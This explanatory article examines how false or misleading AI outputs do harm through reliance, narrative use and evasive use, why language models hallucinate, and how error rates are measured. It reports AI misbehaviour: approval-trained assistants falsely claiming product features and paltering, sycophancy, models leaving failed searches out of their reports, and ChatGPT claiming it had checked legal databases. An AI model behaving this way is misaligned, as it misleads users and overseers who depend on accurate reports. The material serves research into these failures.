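# Harm from false AI outputs: believed as fact, used to support a story, or used to avoid the facts

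## What false AI outputs are and the three ways their use does harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that generate text, images, audio and video sometimes produce material that is false, or that misleads although each part of it is true. The best-known example is a chatbot that states an invented fact in the same tone as a real one. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and generate an answer by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A false answer usually harms nobody until someone uses it, and how they use it largely determines what the damage is and who suffers it.

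Suppose someone asks a town council's chatbot for staff and residents about a road bridge, and it answers, "The 2019 inspection of the Mill Road bridge found no structural defects." No inspection took place in 2019. A clerk drawing up the year's repair list believes the answer and leaves the bridge off. A campaigner who has long thought the council wastes money on roads quotes it in a leaflet she would have written anyway, without much caring whether the inspection happened. Then a crack appears, and at a public meeting a resident asks the head of highways whether anyone has checked the bridge. He knows that nobody has, but he replies that the council's information system shows no defects. A week later, when a reporter finds that there was no inspection, he says that the AI made a mistake.

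The clerk relies on the sentence. Reliance means acting on an AI output, or passing it on, as if it were true. The campaigner makes narrative use of the sentence, which means using a false or misleading output to support a conclusion she already favours. The head of highways makes evasive use of it. He uses the output, and later the fact that a machine produced it, to avoid admitting something he knows. Evasive use does not require a false output. A politician who appears in a damaging but genuine recording can say that AI faked it, and the benefit of such a false claim is called the liar's dividend.

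### False outputs, distorted outputs and hallucinations

A false output is anything an AI system produces that contradicts the best available evidence or refers to something that does not exist. The first part of this definition comes from communication research, where *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses it to define all misinformation, whatever its cause. The second part covers invented inspections, articles and court cases, which often cannot be contradicted by direct evidence. Some answers are hard to check because there is little to compare them with. *Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) gives two examples from business studies. Henry Chesbrough is the one right answer to who coined the term "open innovation", but which company now leads in practising it depends on whose survey one trusts, so an answer can be poorly supported without being plainly false.

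A distorted output can mislead through omission, emphasis or vagueness even if every part of it is true. If the council's chatbot had said that the bridge's last inspection recorded no urgent defects, it might have been right. But the reader would still get the wrong idea of the bridge if that inspection took place eleven years ago and listed nine defects as non-urgent. When a person misleads someone with literally true statements, it is called paltering. Distorted outputs can be harder to catch than false ones because a fact-checker who checks each claim separately finds no errors.

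Hallucination is the usual word for a false or unsupported statement that a model generates as if it were fact, when no one has asked for a falsehood. Definitions vary. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, count false, misleading or inaccurate claims that a system presents as facts. Hannigan and colleagues also include responses that are unfaithful to a source the user has supplied, so a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original document would qualify. They separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the model's training data, from extrinsic ones, which the training data can neither support nor refute. Their example of the extrinsic kind is a chatbot's description of the future business model of the social media platform X. The company's plans are secret, so nothing in the training data could support the answer,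 however sensible it sounds. The chatbot should have answered that it did not know. Declining to answer for lack of confidence is called abstention, and much of the work on hallucination aims to get models to abstain at the right moments.

Disinformation is deliberate falsehood. A forged video made with a video generator is a false output but not a hallucination, because the person who requested it wanted the falsehood. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary in its search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, but Google did not intend to mislead anyone. Shao puts great weight on this difference in origin, arguing that fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy often assume that a message comes from someone with intentions. The difference can quickly disappear in use, though. If the campaigner learns that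 no inspection took place and reprints her leaflet anyway, the same text changes from a hallucination into disinformation.

### Where the three uses come from

People used statements without caring whether they were true long before chatbots existed. In *On Bullshit*, the moral philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares such people with liars. A liar must think he knows the truth, because he designs his falsehood around it and inserts it at a particular point in what his audience believes. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides that he doesn't care whether it is true, since he wants to pass for someone trying to describe the world. Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt likens it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. He also thought bullshit was unavoidable wherever circumstances oblige people to talk about things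 they don't understand.

Psychologists Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) later studied why people bullshit. For *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, they described 18 situations that might tempt a person to do it, asked people in the United States and Canada how often they behaved that way, and analysed 361 people's answers. The answers fell into two groups. Persuasive bullshitting aims to impress, fit in or win people over, usually by overstating what one knows. Evasive bullshitting avoids a direct answer that might embarrass or harm the speaker or someone else. The final scale, which the online library PsyToolkit reproduces, includes one item about trying to change someone's mind and another about a direct answer that might get the speaker into trouble. Littrell and colleagues draw on the philosopher Thomas Carson, who observed that an evasive speaker often says something true but irrelevant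 instead of answering the question.

The statistical evidence for two types is modest. A model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one, but the persuasive factor accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in the answers and the evasive factor for under 7 per cent, which suggests that the two habits tend to go together. The evidence is also limited to what people were willing to report about themselves.

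Hannigan and colleagues extended this research to chatbots. They coined the word botshit for hallucinated chatbot content that a person uncritically uses for a task. In their account, a language model's output is at best "provisional knowledge", which has no effect until someone applies it in a task where legitimacy or accountability matters. The fault therefore lies in the use: a made-up inspection on the clerk's screen is a hallucination, which becomes botshit when it is used in the council's repair plan. They list reasons why people bullshit (to conform, to persuade, to evade) and write that these "likely apply" to people who use hallucinations as well, but they do not develop the point much further. Their subject is how managers can use chatbots safely, and much of the article sorts chatbot work into four modes by how much accuracy matters and how easy it is to check.

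That remark seems to be the closest any single work comes to naming all three uses, and no published classification appears to cover reliance, narrative use and evasive use together. The division here combines earlier ideas. Reliance comes from the idea of uncritical use in the work on botshit, while narrative and evasive use adapt the persuasive and evasive types of bullshitting. Frankfurt gives the reason for separating these two from honest error. A person who relies on a false output wants the truth and has got it wrong, whereas the campaigner and the head of highways can get what they want from the sentence whether or not it is true. The adaptation broadens the original types a little. Persuasive bullshitting in the psychologists' sense is largely about making oneself look knowledgeable, but narrative use covers support for any favoured conclusion, including one the user sincerely holds.

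### From output to harm

Several steps lie between a false AI output and the harm it does, and any of them may fail to happen. An AI system produces the output, someone accepts it or at least lets it stand, and someone uses it in a way that harms particular people. The clerk, for example, believes the false sentence and drops the bridge from the list. The crack then goes unrepaired, which puts the people who drive over the bridge at risk, though the clerk himself may never be harmed.

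The order is the same for the campaigner and the official, but here other people must accept what they are told. The campaigner need not believe her own leaflet, as long as enough readers believe it to shift the vote on the road budget. The head of highways doesn't even need the residents at the meeting to believe that the bridge is sound. It is enough that they stop asking, or that nobody can establish afterwards who should have known. The residents lose an answer that the council owed them, as well as time, because the crack keeps growing while everyone argues about software.

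Remedies can also act at these steps. A model that abstains from answering produces no false output. A professional duty to check outputs can stop people from accepting false ones. A provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that shows its origin and editing history, can do the same when people need to know whether a recording is genuine. Some properties of models make harm more likely. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, produces outputs that fit a story the user already believes.

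### Other ways of sorting the harm

Shao divides the problem into supply and demand. Supply covers the causes of hallucinations: the limits of human knowledge, gaps and biases in the training data, the opacity of the models and weak filtering of their outputs. Demand covers how people interpret and react to hallucinations, which Shao examines at the level of institutions, groups and individuals. Shao calls the framework provisional, partly because the two sides overlap when a vague or loaded prompt helps produce a falsehood. The framework covers the clerk, who trusted a fluent sentence, and the campaigner, since Shao lists motivated reasoning among the ways hallucinations may spread through groups. It does not obviously cover the head of highways, who knew the truth throughout.

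Broader classifications of AI harm tend to sort by the type of content or the intent behind it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) distinguishes between deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio, often of real people), inflated claims about AI products, large volumes of fabricated news, and "slop" (low-quality content in bulk). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates the deliberate use of AI by criminals and political actors to manipulate people from content that manipulates people without anyone intending it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) starts with types of misuse, such as propaganda and deception, and then identifies the harms they can produce.

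Two other schemes deal more closely with what people do with an output. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) includes overreliance as a separate category in its taxonomy, and notes elsewhere that people who make decisions based on false beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists false content and diffused responsibility as separate mechanisms of harm, and associates diffused responsibility with a lack of ways to establish liability. Both mechanisms apply when an official blames a chatbot for his own silence.

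The best source for counts of actual cases is the study by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They selected the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault from two public repositories of reported AI failures, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand for the type of output, the people affected, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They identified 41 kinds of harm and 14 "failure modes", their term for the ways a system, its makers, its users or the society around it cause harm.

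Hallucination is a contributing failure in 56 of the incidents, about one in nine. Improper use, where someone gives a system work that calls for professional training or is subject to industry standards and then fails to review the result properly, appears in 23. Malicious use appears in 198, far more than any other failure, and a large part of it consists of deepfakes used for impersonation, scams, nonconsensual sexual images, and false scenes about politicians and voters. One incident can carry several codes. When someone had submitted AI-invented material to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use, and judged that the harm needed both.

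Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake or the general public. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness in accountability, because those who benefit from the tool bear little of its risk. Hallucination, however, was the most frequent failure among harms to the people and organisations that used or supplied a system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds had found that the direct user was usually the victim and that most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI itself, but the earlier team used language models to classify the incidents, which could explain some of the difference.

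All these figures describe what people report. A deepfake of a celebrity makes the news, but an employee who pastes a chatbot's answer into a memo has reason to hide it. Both databases treat an incident as a single event, so they capture little gradual harm, and over-reliance appears as a harm in only one of 499 cases. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the coders assumed the worst. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for example, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and had hurt the user badly. Li and colleagues also state that they cannot infer causes from such reports, only which failures and harms occur together. The ratio of 198 to 56 therefore does not measure how much more damage malice does than hallucination.

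The three uses map unevenly onto this coding. Improper use is close to reliance. Narrative use is scattered, with much of it probably among the 95 incidents of political manipulation or interference. Evasive use has no code. The nearest is "contested use", which covers seven incidents in which it was unclear whether anyone had used generative AI. Li and colleagues give the example of a false accusation of academic dishonesty, which differs from evasive use because the accused person is wrongly suspected of using AI and is not using it to avoid the facts.

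### What the division adds, and where it blurs

The main benefit of sorting false outputs by use is practical, because the right remedy depends on how the output was used. A more accurate chatbot would have protected the clerk. The campaigner would have lost one line of her leaflet and looked for another. The head of highways would have been almost as well off, because a vague or irrelevant answer would have served him equally at the meeting. A fall in a model's hallucination rate is therefore good evidence of less harm from reliance, but rather weak evidence of less harm from the other two uses. The proof required also differs. Showing reliance requires proof that a person believed the output and acted on it. Showing narrative use requires some sign that the conclusion came before the evidence. Showing evasive use requires identifying a fact that the person knew, or had a duty to find out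 and state.

In real cases, these uses often overlap. The campaigner may sincerely believe the sentence about the bridge, in which case she relies on it while also using it to support her story, and her settled opinion explains why she never checked it. The clerk may begin with reliance and move to evasion when his manager asks about the repair list and he answers that the chatbot told him so. That answer would be true, but it would leave out that checking was his job. The labels apply to uses, so one person can fall under two of them. Incident reports rarely establish what someone was thinking, so a later reader has to judge from what the person did and had reason to know. When the motive is unclear, reliance is the safer reading because it accuses nobody of bad faith.

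### Whether software can bullshit

Several philosophers apply Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to the chatbot itself, and one group of researchers has built a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature community site, rejects this as a category mistake. It argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter is a speaker with beliefs and an attitude to the truth, while a language model computes likely sequences of text and has no attitudes. On this view, calling a model indifferent to truth is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its result. The essay also warns that treating programs as persons leads to misplaced blame and confusion about who is responsible.

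DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, defends the word "bullshit" by arguing that one can judge a statement without judging a mind. Suppose a chatbot with no access to shipping records says a parcel should arrive in three to five business days. The answer sounds informed but has no evidence behind it, whatever goes on inside the program. DeVilling calls this "bullshit without bullshitter", and his test is whether the system's confidence in asserting a statement depends on the impression it makes on its audience rather than on the evidence for it. That is a sensible standard for outputs, though it is no longer quite Frankfurt's, since Frankfurt's bullshitter necessarily misrepresents what he is up to. The critic's own essay has a similar problem, because it describes some scientific-sounding AI systems as "synthetic epistemic fraud, even in the absence of intention", which is at least as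 odd as attributing indifference to something without a mind.

The three uses do not depend on which side of this argument is right, because the attitudes that define them belong to people. Content becomes botshit only when a person uses it uncritically, and Hannigan and colleagues say that the motives behind human bullshit do not explain why chatbots hallucinate. They also warn organisations that it is not enough to say an algorithm was behind a decision that went wrong.

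## How language models come to state falsehoods and half-truths

A chatbot can invent a bridge inspection for several reasons, most of which go back to how developers build the language model behind it. In the first step, pretraining, a computer adjusts the model to predict the text in a very large collection as well as it can. The result, a base model, can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the base model further so that it answers questions helpfully, using test scores and people's ratings to judge whether it has improved. Many products also connect the finished model to a search engine or a store of documents, and falsehoods can enter at this step as well as during pretraining and post-training.

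### Gaps and errors in the training data

Some falsehoods come from the training text, which contains factual errors that base models repeat. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of test questions on which models reproduce common misconceptions. A model that repeats a popular myth may be giving the most common answer in its data rather than guessing, so a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which of the two happened.

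Facts missing from the training text are harder to deal with. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model without search can give the right date only if the date was in its training text. Most people's birthdays appear there rarely or never.

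Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning adapts an estimate by the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a one in five chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in the training text appear only once, many other facts are probably missing from it. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each has only one wording, and that the training text contains no errors. The last two assumptions don't hold for real text, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates.

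### Next-word prediction

Correcting every error in the training text would not stop a model from stating falsehoods, because pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to real text and doesn't test whether a new sentence is true. A base model learns the form "so-and-so's birthday is on such a date" very well and can complete it for anybody, whether or not the date is right.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the text generator into a judge of truth. They take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count the model as calling a statement valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. The threshold is one divided by the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

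error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where the error rate is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and the misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. V and E are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. For a birthday V/E is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, plus the valid answer "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities above the threshold differ from the real frequencies of such text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit. So where a model cannot tell true from false, a good fit to the training text more or less guarantees errors. Spelling causes few problems by comparison, because its patterns repeat.

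The proof applies to any system that fits the probabilities of text, whether or not it produces one word at a time, so the phrase "next-word prediction" is a little misleading here.

Some errors are unrelated to missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and this word might reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides its letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model, assuming that the two had similar training data.

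### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing is therefore better than leaving a blank, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

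Their remedy is an old one from school examinations. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the question states. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, but one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 gives 9. Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adjust to it, as students do when they know how an examiner marks errors.

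*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work in *Nature*, shows the incentive on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate above three-quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

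Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple fix on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. For GPT-5, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, but right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. When each question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the fix improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 or 9 points, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

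That experiment shows which scoring rules favour a more cautious model, but the claim that accuracy scores caused a particular product's hallucinations remains an inference from how companies choose between models. Training experiments give the inference some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" during post-training and found that a moderate reward significantly cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the answer to be. A model that abstains well on tests with a stated confidence threshold may therefore not do so in ordinary use.

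### Training on human approval

Much post-training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this can reward fabrication, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The same preference can produce half-truths and flattery.

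Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested how approval training affects four forms of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent wording with no substance, as when an assistant credits a red car with "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as when an assistant says that studies suggest a product may help in some cases. Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises an investment fund's past returns but omits its high risk. Unverified claims are assertions made without evidence, such as a promise of much faster drone deliveries. Their classification also includes sycophancy, which is not one of the four.

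#### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues are also the group behind the Bullshit Index, which measures how loosely a model's claims follow its own estimates of what is true. For each statement they record a "belief", which is the probability that the model gives to "true" when they put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question. They then record whether the model claims in its answer that the statement is true (1) or false (0). The index is

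BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

If a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims true, true, false and false, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index about 0.01. If it instead claims that the third statement is true, it asserts something it gave only a 20 per cent chance of being true. The correlation then falls to about 0.65 and the index rises to about 0.35. The index ignores the sign of r, so a model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score near 0. This matches Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, pays attention to the truth. It also means that a low index does not prove honesty, and Liang and colleagues check the sign of r separately. A low index does not prove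 accuracy either, since a model can faithfully report a mistaken belief.

#### The shopping experiment

The main experiment used a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios, each offering three products. The shopper could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it did not, or left the entry blank. They compared the small open model Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

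| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the approval training, more than 80 per cent of answers received the top satisfaction rating, as intended. But the assistant's claims depended much less on the facts. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, while the model's internal probabilities changed much less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training affected whether the model reported the truth more than it affected the model's estimates of what was true.

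All four forms of misleading language became more common in the shop after RLHF. Paltering rose by 57.8 per cent, unverified claims by 55.6, empty rhetoric by 39.8 and weasel words by 26.8. The increases on two other sets of questions were only about 4 to 10 per cent, so the shop seems to be an extreme case. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form reduced the value that shoppers got from their choices. Paltering did the most damage after RLHF, when the loss from it nearly doubled from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. The loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

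In tests on a wider group of models, telling a model to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percentage points and paltering by 11.5. Asking an assistant to serve both the user and a company with its own interests increased all four forms.

On political questions, weasel words were the most common form in all five models tested. They appeared in 36 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions of political opinion and 83 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's, and in 91 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories. Some of these answers may not be evasive, because a qualifier can also be an honest sign of disagreement among experts. When the prompt included a left- or right-leaning viewpoint, paltering in Llama-3.3-70b's answers rose from 0 to 19 per cent.

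#### How far the results reach

The models in these tests were small or are now old. Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which Liang and colleagues compared before and after RLHF, date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger models in the other tests are also several generations behind. The training aimed at satisfaction right after the chat, before a shopper could discover that a feature was missing. Commercial developers also use other training goals, so the jump from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent is evidence of what approval training can do, but weak evidence of how often current products mislead people.

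The counts of the four forms are also weakened by the labelling, which was done by another language model. When people labelled the same kind of material, they hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labelling model matched the majority of people 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always when at least 80 per cent of them agreed. The results for claims about product features are more reliable because the researchers could check those claims against a table of known facts, although a language model sorted those answers too.

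By contrast, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is likely because approval training helps when raters can recognise an error and does harm when they cannot. The shopper saw only prices, and so could not catch a false claim about a feature.

### Faulty retrieved sources

Retrieval is meant to fill the gaps in a model's training. A search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. If a passage is false, the answer may be false too, as when Google's AI Overview repeated the April Fools' joke.

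A model can also misreport a good source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from the search company Vectara, describes models that add unsupported information or contradict the text in front of them even when that text is relevant, so a cited claim can still be wrong. In a conversation, a model can also base later answers on an earlier mistake. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and it requires a citation for each factual claim. An automated judge then looks up the evidence, reading full texts where it can.

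Sometimes a model's search fails and its answer doesn't mention this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a test using tasks that would normally need a search, but with the search tool unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the final message left out the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened ten times as often with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the results overstate how often users would see it.

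### Error rates in late 2026

#### Closed-book questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. The test is closed-book, so models answer without documents or web search. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result, with 79 per cent of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12 per cent of questions incorrectly.

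The same table of results includes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. Of every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 fails to get 21 right and gives a wrong answer to about 12 of those, so its rate is more than half. The rate does not measure how often a model lacks the answer, so a model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it usually abstains. The third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards.

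Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the new model a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on an internal test, compared with 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later OpenAI had changed the figures to 2 and 9.4 per cent, and by the next day it had restored the originals. OpenAI told her that most tests vary by a few percentage points with the version and set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the system card did not give the number of questions. The card's section on hallucinations describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use. The card does not describe the test as closed-book.

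#### Summaries and web search

A summary should be faithful to the document the user supplied. Vectara has publicly ranked models on this since 2023 and later replaced its test with a harder one that uses a private set of articles. The test measures faithfulness to the article, not how much the model knows, so a summary can pass even if it repeats the article's mistakes.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports the launch results of the test by Fan and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases with web search and about 60 per cent without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2 per cent of cases with search. Both models date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these figures are better evidence of how much search helps on hard questions than of how current models perform.

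#### Why the rates do not compare

These numbers do not show that a model with web search makes more errors than one without, because they were measured differently. The 4 per cent for Gemini 4 is a share of the responses it failed to get right, while the 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from conversations that researchers designed to be difficult and in which every factual claim needed support. OpenAI's conversations come from users who had already found a mistake. The same model on the same test can have an error rate of 12 per cent or over 50 per cent, depending on the denominator.

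The graders also differ. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a program that looks for an exact match can reject a right answer because its wording is not on the list. Automatic judges of summaries also make mistakes, and the limits of earlier detectors led researchers at Vectara to develop a new one using examples that people had labelled. Companies often report a model's best result across reasoning settings, but customers may use a different setting. A count of factual errors would miss most of the paltering in the shopping experiment, since an answer about an investment fund can be accurate in every detail and still hide the risk.

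### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

There are several arguments that hallucination can never disappear. Theoretical work reviewed by Kalai and colleagues finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full variety of valid ones. Some problems also require too much computation. For example, no program can quickly decipher a strongly encrypted message, however much data it was trained on. Other questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone whose date of birth isn't in any record. The lower bound for base models also supports this conclusion.

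Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the broader claim, they describe a program that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate. Their bound allows for it because the bound rules out only a model that is both free of errors and well fitted to the frequencies in its training text, and post-training can break that fit.

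Much of this dispute depends on whether the system has to answer. If it must always give a definite reply, it will sometimes be wrong. It can avoid false statements if it is allowed to abstain, but it becomes less useful, and how much less depends on how many good answers it must give up. Proving that some errors will remain also does not establish how common they will be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, still describes hallucination as a fundamental challenge for all large language models.

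Measured hallucination rates have fallen. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28 per cent on its closed-book test, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later the lowest was 4 per cent, but the company had in the meantime removed questions that had become too easy, so the size of the fall is uncertain. OpenAI's internal figures fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent between two successive models on the same test.

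Newer models are not always better, however. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 had more factual knowledge than its competitors but gave wrong answers more often and less often responded that it did not know. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

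## Why people accept AI outputs without checking them

Even the best models of late 2026 give some wrong answers, and the harm these do depends partly on whether anyone checks them. The clerk in the bridge example could have opened the inspection file, but he saw no particular reason to, because the sentence on his screen named a year and a bridge, sounded like something an engineer would write, and came from the council's own system.

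*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use such systems, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Almost all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so it is often unclear whether people who accepted a false answer never doubted it or doubted it but didn't check.

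### How chatbots defeat the usual tests of a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) examines five of the ways readers judge a stranger's claim and argues that they work badly on chatbots.

One way to judge an AI output without checking it is to consider the source's authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have any, because it models how people write about the world and not the world itself. That seems too strong now that the best models answer most questions correctly on hard factual tests, and his main examples come from 2023 versions of ChatGPT. But he also points out that users can infer little from one chatbot's measured error rate about another chatbot, a different topic or the same chatbot after an update. Users may instead rely on the reputation of whoever runs the system. Hannigan and colleagues expect people to believe a chatbot more readily if a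 respected organisation built it, although that is weak evidence that any particular answer is correct.

People also use style to judge whether a writer knows a subject. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually learn the language of a subject along with its content. Language models can write in an expert's style even when they get the facts wrong, so style is an unreliable guide to the accuracy of their outputs. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Wharton researcher Steven Shaw similarly describes AI as speaking with confidence and showing few signs of doubt.

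Checking whether an answer is plausible also helps readers reject absurd ones. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name alone shows that this is wrong. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot may phrase a guess the same way as a fact. The sentence about the bridge, for example, would easily pass this test.

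People often test a source on something they know before trusting it on something they don't. This works fairly well with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But a model's correct answers to easy questions are weak evidence that it will answer hard ones correctly, because models make more mistakes about facts that are rare in their training text. For example, ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then make mistakes about a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name.

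The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus sees little value in asking several chatbots, or the same one several times. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting invented cases. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. Asking again can still help when the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by having it abstain when two attempts disagreed, though this can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

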